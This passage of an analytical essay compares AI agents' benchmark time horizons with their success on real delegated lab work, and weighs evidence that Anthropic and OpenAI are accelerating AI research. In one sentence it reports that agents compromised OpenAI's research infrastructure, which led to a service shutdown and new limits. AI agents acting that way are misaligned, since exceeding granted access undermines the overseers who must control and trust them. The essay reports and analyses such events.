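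If Naam used the same internal horizons for the matched comparison, the benchmark horizon was about 33 × 12 minutes, or 6.6 hours, for OpenAI's models and about 41 × 9 minutes, or 6.2 hours, for Google's. The benchmarks therefore imply that these models can reliably complete tasks that take most of a working day, while in the companies' own data they reliably complete tasks that take about ten minutes.

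The ratio of 33 is a better measure of external validity than 133, because it compares the same models' test results with their real work. The larger ratio also includes the difference between those models and the best ones available, which accounts for a factor of about four.

### Checking the 12-minute figure

OpenAI's published success rates provide a rough check on the 12 minutes. The logistic curve described earlier can be written in terms of the odds of failure:

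(1 − p) / p = (t / h)^b

In October, agents succeeded unaided on 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so the odds of failure were 54/46, or 1.17. On the four-to-eight-hour tasks, the odds were 65/35, or 1.86. Tasks twice as long therefore had 1.58 times the odds of failure, which gives a slope of b = log2(1.58) ≈ 0.66.

If a typical task in the shorter group took 2.8 hours, the 50% horizon was about 2.2 hours. At 80% success, the odds of failure are 0.25, so the 80% horizon would be 2.2 × 0.25^(1/0.66) ≈ 0.27 hours, or 16 minutes. This is fairly close to Naam's 12 minutes and would reduce the ratio from 33 to about 25.

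The estimate is fragile because it is based on tasks that agents usually failed, yet it predicts the task length at which they would usually succeed. If their success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, which is still far below 6.6 hours.

The gap is smaller at 50% reliability. With a slope of b = 1, a model with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours has a 50% horizon of about 26 hours, which is 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. This gap is still large, but it is about half the gap at 80%.

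The same method gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes for March. Over seven months, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling roughly every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about a quarter. Naam similarly finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

The two horizons suggest different rates of improvement. Agents at OpenAI became much better at finishing long tasks but still failed many short ones. The gain on long tasks helps a researcher who can check the results, but an agent working unsupervised needs reliability, which improved much less.

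### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that the Epoch Capabilities Index is not the ideal measure of what a model can do. Converting index scores into time horizons means using the relationship between the two, in models that have both, to predict horizons for models that have only an index score.

The relationship between index scores and time horizons may change over time. Epoch AI found that growth in the best index scores sped up by 90% in 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40%. If horizons had been doubling twice a year before the change, a conversion based only on older models would predict 3.8 doublings a year afterward, when the true rate would be 2.8. After two years, the predicted horizons would be about four times the actual ones.

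Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If every five points corresponded to a doubling of the horizon, the horizon at the top of this interval would be 2.6 times as long as the one at the bottom.

Measured horizons would not solve the problem, because they are very imprecise for strong models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But a ratio of 33 is about five doublings, and an unreliable conversion could account for one or two of them, which would leave most of the gap.

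Naam's other comparison doesn't depend on the index. The time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. Because the scenario's horizons were forecasts, the comparison is evidence that the scenario was wrong about real work, but weaker evidence about whether a given test score predicts such work.

Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, at least without help. A researcher might ask an agent to reproduce a result that came from a bug, or to read a file it has no permission to open. Such tasks would lower the 80% horizon most, as flawed tasks in a test do. The table shows the effect for an agent whose 50% horizon on possible tasks is 26.4 hours, assuming a slope of b = 1.

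| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6 hours |
| 10% | 3.3 hours |
| 15% | 1.7 hours |
| 19% | 20 minutes |
| 20% or more | None |

If slightly more than 19% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be 12 minutes, so impossible tasks alone could produce Naam's ratio of 33. A classifier that often marked successes as failures would have the same effect.

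But impossible tasks can't easily explain OpenAI's other results. If 19% of tasks were impossible, the agent in the table would still succeed on about 73% of two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on only 46%. About half of the tasks would have to be impossible to lower the rate that far. Impossible tasks could therefore account for much of the gap at 80% success, but agents must also have had trouble with many tasks that were possible.

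A third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. In November, Cotra reported that Anthropic had told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision.

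This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates. Anthropic estimated a share of all its research and development work, weighted by human working time, and relied partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI counted successes only among tasks that researchers had delegated. If OpenAI's researchers delegated 40% of their work and agents completed 46% of it unaided, agents would be doing about 18% of the total. OpenAI's agents could therefore have a higher success rate than Anthropic's and still do a smaller share of the work.

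Naam answers that Anthropic has not released data of similar detail and quality, and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on the company's progress. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic is ahead. A lead would not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare OpenAI's and Google's models with those companies' own internal results. Such a lead would still matter for forecasts, since the first company to automate its research might not be one that published its data.

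### Why the two measures differ

The two measures may not use the same kind of human time. METR's times mostly come from skilled people who are new to the code. OpenAI estimated how long a person would take, but did not specify in its September report how well that person knows the project. If OpenAI had an experienced insider in mind, its times would be much shorter than METR's for the same work.

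In METR's internal-code experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. By those ratios, work that takes a newcomer 6.6 hours would take an insider 22 minutes to 1.3 hours, and the gap with OpenAI's 12 minutes would shrink from 33-fold to between 2-fold and 7-fold. The difference in speed between newcomers and insiders could be the largest single reason for Naam's result. However, METR's ratios came from only a few tasks, and an AI classifier may have lacked the information about OpenAI's code needed to estimate an insider's time.

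Even if this explains most of the gap, anyone applying a benchmark horizon to a laboratory would first have to convert newcomers' hours into insiders' hours. Errors in METR's human completion times have a smaller effect. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered would by itself leave a gap of at least 14-fold.

Most tests also have no equivalent of human intervention. An agent in METR's suite works until it finishes or runs out of time or budget. At a laboratory, a researcher may step in because the agent is stuck, or to save an hour, add an idea or change the goal. In many of these cases the agent would have finished alone, so the share of tasks it completes without help understates what it can do.

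Some human interventions are good practice. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. If a company counted the engineer's answer as an intervention, the task would not count as an unaided success, even though the agent did all the technical work and was right to ask.

OpenAI's agents also worked under restrictions that tests don't have. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with significant new limits. Such limits could make agents fail at tasks they would otherwise complete. They are also part of real research, since a laboratory can't safely give an agent every permission that would help it.

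Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably raises OpenAI's published success rate. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks have uncertain outcomes, and agents succeed on 46% of the other 80, or about 37 tasks. The true rate for all 100 is then anywhere between 37% and 57%. The uncertain tasks are likely to include many of the most open-ended requests, such as explaining why a result looks odd. If agents are worse at these, the published rate is too high, and OpenAI's data are more like a contained test than they seem.

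Researchers' choice of tasks could also raise the success rate. People don't usually delegate a job they expect an agent to fail, while METR's agents have to attempt every task in the suite. But researchers may do quick, familiar jobs themselves and delegate the ones that have given them trouble, which would lower it. The effect on Naam's ratio depends on which habit is more common.

These differences could explain a large part of the gap, but their sizes are unknown and several work in opposite directions. Naam's comparison is strong evidence that a six-hour benchmark horizon does not mean agents reliably do six hours of a researcher's work. It is weaker evidence that agents lack the ability, because an agent with the same information, permissions and help as an employee might do much better.

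OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by timing its own staff on a random sample of the tasks, recording why people intervened, and having researchers regrade some of the classifier's decisions. If the agents' horizon were still close to 12 minutes after these checks, the tests would clearly overstate how reliably agents can work in a laboratory.

### Contained results that laboratories have used

Agents that are unreliable on delegated tasks can still produce results that a laboratory can use. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs. Language models propose changes to a program, a verifier scores each new version, and the system uses the best versions as starting points for more changes.

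Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The 1% overall saving is an example of Amdahl's law. Code that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a 1% saving suggests that this code took up roughly 5% of the training time. Even making it infinitely fast would have saved only about 5%. To gain much more from this kind of work, a laboratory would have to speed up many such pieces of code.

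These tasks were contained in most respects, since each had a clear goal and a program to score each attempt, but they were also real problems at a frontier laboratory. Where a laboratory can already score its work automatically, the skills that tests like RE-Bench measure apply directly. People at Google still had to identify the problems and build the scoring programs.

AlphaEvolve also benefits from making many attempts, which helps explain why such results are consistent with OpenAI's 25% success rate on inference and serving code. Suppose each attempt to speed up a program has a 1% chance of working. A record of delegated tasks would show a 1% success rate, but a system that makes 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one improvement.

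Agents have also taken over some everyday technical work. OpenAI says its staff find them particularly good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026. One team stopped holding them and now spends the time improving its systems. Posts in one of the company's main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI did not know of another human-run channel where people were asking those questions instead.

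This evidence is useful because it describes a change in the researchers' behavior rather than their estimates of their own productivity. They stopped asking colleagues for help, presumably because agents were good enough. It also concerns operational work, which contained tests mostly omit and which some forecasters expected to be a serious obstacle. But researchers can usually tell when a broken experiment works again, so even this task has a fairly clear measure of success.

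Evidence about agents' contribution to research ideas is more limited. For its November report, OpenAI interviewed researchers about their use of AI. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers credited a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a model, so helping to generate such insights would be a direct contribution to frontier research.

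It is unclear how much Codex contributed, because "helped" could mean that it proposed an important idea or that it ran the analysis in which a person noticed something. The same interviewees criticized the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", low-quality output that someone else has to sort through. Still, one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage over agents in coming up with ideas.

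More output also requires more checking. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts after finding a sign error that undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. The Rundown AI suggests that laboratories may have to spend more time on replication and review as agents produce more candidate improvements to AI. Checking an improvement could cost far more than finding a sign error, since one that works in a small model may need a large training run to confirm it.

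## Measures of a whole laboratory's pace

Agents can fail at many long tasks and still help a laboratory a great deal. If they are contributing to research, its models should be improving faster than before. METR looked for such an acceleration at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. In November, OpenAI published a record of how its base models have improved since GPT-3.5.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

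METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

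Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records, and data on computing power and staffing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the models, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times.

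Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and describe where redactions mattered, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

METR's access also revealed that the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report differed in how they described AI's effect on the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic put the effect below a factor of two (Benzinga, 2026). In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk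 Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### From benchmark scores to a growth rate

METR's public evidence comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind has to combine benchmarks of very different difficulty. It does so by estimating a capability C for each model, a difficulty D for each benchmark, and a number a for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

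expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160, and a is 0.1 for both. A model that scores 73% on the easier one should have a capability of about 150, which predicts a score of 27% on the harder one. If the model scores 35% there instead, that result alone would imply a capability of about 154, so the program's estimate falls between 150 and 154.

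METR next had to date each model. For models that Anthropic never released, it could use the day when most employees gained access. It then compared the slope of the scores before October 2025 with the slope afterwards, and found that the later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's data and gives the later slope as about 29 points a year. This implies an earlier slope of about 15 points a year, so Anthropic gained in one year roughly what would previously have taken two.

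The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. That uncertainty has a large effect on rates calculated over short periods. On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and its updated version scored 134.3 in October, a rate of 12.6 points a year. Given the interval around the October score, the rate could have been from slightly below zero to 26 points a year.

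The result also depends on the choice of scale, because index points have no natural unit. A rise from 130 to 140 may not represent as much progress as a rise from 150 to 160. If each point above Anthropic's October 2025 level represented half as much improvement as a point below it, 29 points a year would count as 14.5, and the acceleration would disappear. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

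### A jump, a catch-up or a lasting change

Part of the rise came with Claude Mythos, which replaced Opus as Anthropic's largest model family. dprkay finds that a one-time jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matches the data well. Future models could help distinguish between these descriptions. With an old slope of 15 points a year, Anthropic would gain about 29 points in the next year on METR's trend, 24 on dprkay's, and 15 if Mythos brought only a one-time jump.

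In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have believed in a jump alone, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Including recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread that still receives new posts, compares companies in response to METR's report. The slope of OpenAI's index trend roughly doubled in 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were too weak then. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

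This would help explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. A company adopting methods its rivals already use can speed up more than the field as a whole. METR offers two other possible explanations for the lower figure, that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

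METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist about how the acceleration began, because it thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. They disagree about what has kept progress fast since then.

### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR guesses that by October 2026, AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as a cause, a conclusion it holds with much more confidence than the 80% estimate. Larger models need more computing power to train, so the finding also makes model size a weaker explanation. But steady growth in computing power can still produce an occasional jump if a company devotes its processors to one unusually large model.

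Inputs other than training could still have contributed. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. Tadepalli has argued that computing power for experiments could also have grown faster.

In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Under Greenblatt's rule, this would make progress 12^0.55 ≈ 3.9 times as fast, nearly double METR's estimate. Either the rule gives too high a figure or, more likely given the record of such surveys, the staff overestimated their speedup.

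The effect of AI alone depends on both the overall pace and AI's share of the gain:

pace due to AI = 1 + share × (overall pace − 1)

| Overall pace | If AI caused 50% of the gain | If AI caused 80% of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

All three paces fall within the range METR reports for its index, so the public evidence is consistent with either a modest or a very large contribution from AI.

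Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause. AI doesn't have to account for the whole doubling. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. But if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, as nostalgebraist's comparison suggests, METR's ratio overstates how far the company has moved beyond a normal pace.

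### The circularity problem

A capability index is built from benchmarks, so its growth can't be independent evidence that benchmarks measure the right abilities. Most of the component tests have clear goals and answers that a program or another model can grade. METR acknowledges that the acceleration might be limited to such tasks.

The index is still informative about Anthropic's output. Models that do well on a wide range of tests are difficult to produce, so if Anthropic is producing them faster, something about its research has changed. But it is circular to use the rising index to argue that agents are doing real research, and then use that conclusion to argue that benchmark scores predict research ability.

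Training aimed at benchmarks could also have raised the growth rate, but only if its yearly effect increased. Suppose general ability adds 12 index points a year and benchmark-specific training adds three. The slope stays at 15 as long as neither changes. If the training began to add 17 points a year, the slope would rise to 29 with no change in general progress. Agents could make this more likely, because they are good at raising measurable scores.

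A test that developers have not targeted provides a partial check on the faster progress seen on other measures. Progress on WeirdML V2 has not accelerated. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has focused on other setups, whereas WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If that is right, the faster progress on other measures depends partly on how closely those tests resemble the training.

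Some signs of acceleration don't involve benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at revenue and the price of computing power in the spring of 2026. Revenue was growing faster because of Anthropic, and processors might have been getting more expensive, as one would expect if better algorithms made them more valuable. But revenue also depends on sales and competition, and Todd thought Anthropic's growth might slow once it caught up with OpenAI. Todd also doubted at the time that AI was making researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration.

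### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a measure that depends much less on the choice of tasks. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

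loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%, its loss is (0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 3 ≈ 1.07. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 2.9, so loss is also called log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2.9 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens.

Measuring the loss requires no verifier, scaffold or human baseline. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning either, so training on benchmark-like tasks at that stage can't improve it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve in response.

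OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

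Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record of 13 models, leaving out an internal model. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, a model would reach that range in about five or six months at the new rate, or roughly three years at the old one.

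Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as evidence that pretraining continues to improve models. The record is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's research has become seven times as fast, because the earlier rate was so low. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by 0.08, more than three and a half years of progress at 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the loss hardly changed over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

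Part of this flat period could be an artefact, because OpenAI switched to a different tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer divides a passage into 300 tokens and the new one divides it into 270. A model with a total loss of 273 on the passage would have a loss per token of 0.91 with the old tokenizer and 1.01 with the new one, so it would appear to have got worse although its predictions were equally good. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the switch could hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord is also concerned that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

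gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a simpler cause. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. It could then apply two years of accumulated research, and computing power it had not yet used for pretraining, in quick succession. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

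The arithmetic of scaling supports this account. Loss tends to fall by a similar amount each time effective computing power, which includes gains from more efficient methods, doubles, so a loss that falls seven times as fast needs about seven times as many doublings a year. If OpenAI's effective computing power for pretraining had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow about 2,200-fold (3^7) a year. If it had been growing by only 30% a year, it would now have to grow about sixfold (1.3^7). The sixfold increase is far easier to believe, and it would mean that OpenAI had returned to fast scaling after a near standstill.

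The acceleration looks smaller when averaged over the whole period. If OpenAI reached a loss of 0.76 in the autumn of 2026, the loss had fallen by about 0.04 a year since GPT-4, roughly double the earlier rate. AI may still have helped OpenAI solve its pretraining problems, but the size of its contribution can't be determined from this record.

The loss and the indexes also show progress speeding up at different times. The best scores on Epoch AI's index began to grow almost twice as fast in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026 the loss fell much faster, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's index, the MCI, shows a matching acceleration.

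METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Loss measures a single prediction, while a benchmark score may depend on thousands of tokens of reasoning. A company could make its models much better at reasoning without lowering the loss, or lower the loss without making long reasoning more productive. Loss avoids many of the flaws of contained tests, but it misses much of what makes an agent useful and doesn't test whether a model can choose an experiment.

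### A faster laboratory with people in charge

A laboratory can speed up a great deal while its agents are still poor at open-ended research, because people can make the decisions that agents can't. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try many more.

Suppose a researcher can implement ten ideas a month by hand, and each has a 5% chance of working. That gives an expected 0.5 useful discoveries a month. With an agent writing the code, the researcher can try 40 ideas. The extra 30 seemed less promising, so perhaps 2% of them work, which adds 0.6 discoveries. The researcher's expected output more than doubles, although the agent chose none of the ideas. If there were only enough processors for 20 experiments a month, expected output would be 1.4 times the original.

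METR's description of Anthropic fits this example. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon. Anthropic could therefore have reached a doubled pace with agents that are excellent engineers but weak researchers, as they were in the shadow evaluations, so the doubled pace doesn't show that contained scores predict the ability to do closed-loop research.

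Scores on contained tests may nevertheless have led people to expect too little help from AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Davidson was also surprised by how much extra research labour Anthropic seemed to have gained from about two years' worth of progress on the index. If METR is right about AI's contribution, an agent can be worth more to a laboratory than its scores suggest, even when it can't run a project alone.

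Forecasters disagree about whether the gains will compound. Cotra calculates that if they do, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Davidson concludes more narrowly that progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training computing power, which counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps on its own. This doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power will eventually cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some of the best algorithms may also work only in larger models, so researchers could not discover them without larger training runs. A laboratory heading for such a limit could look much the same in 2026 as one with no limit.
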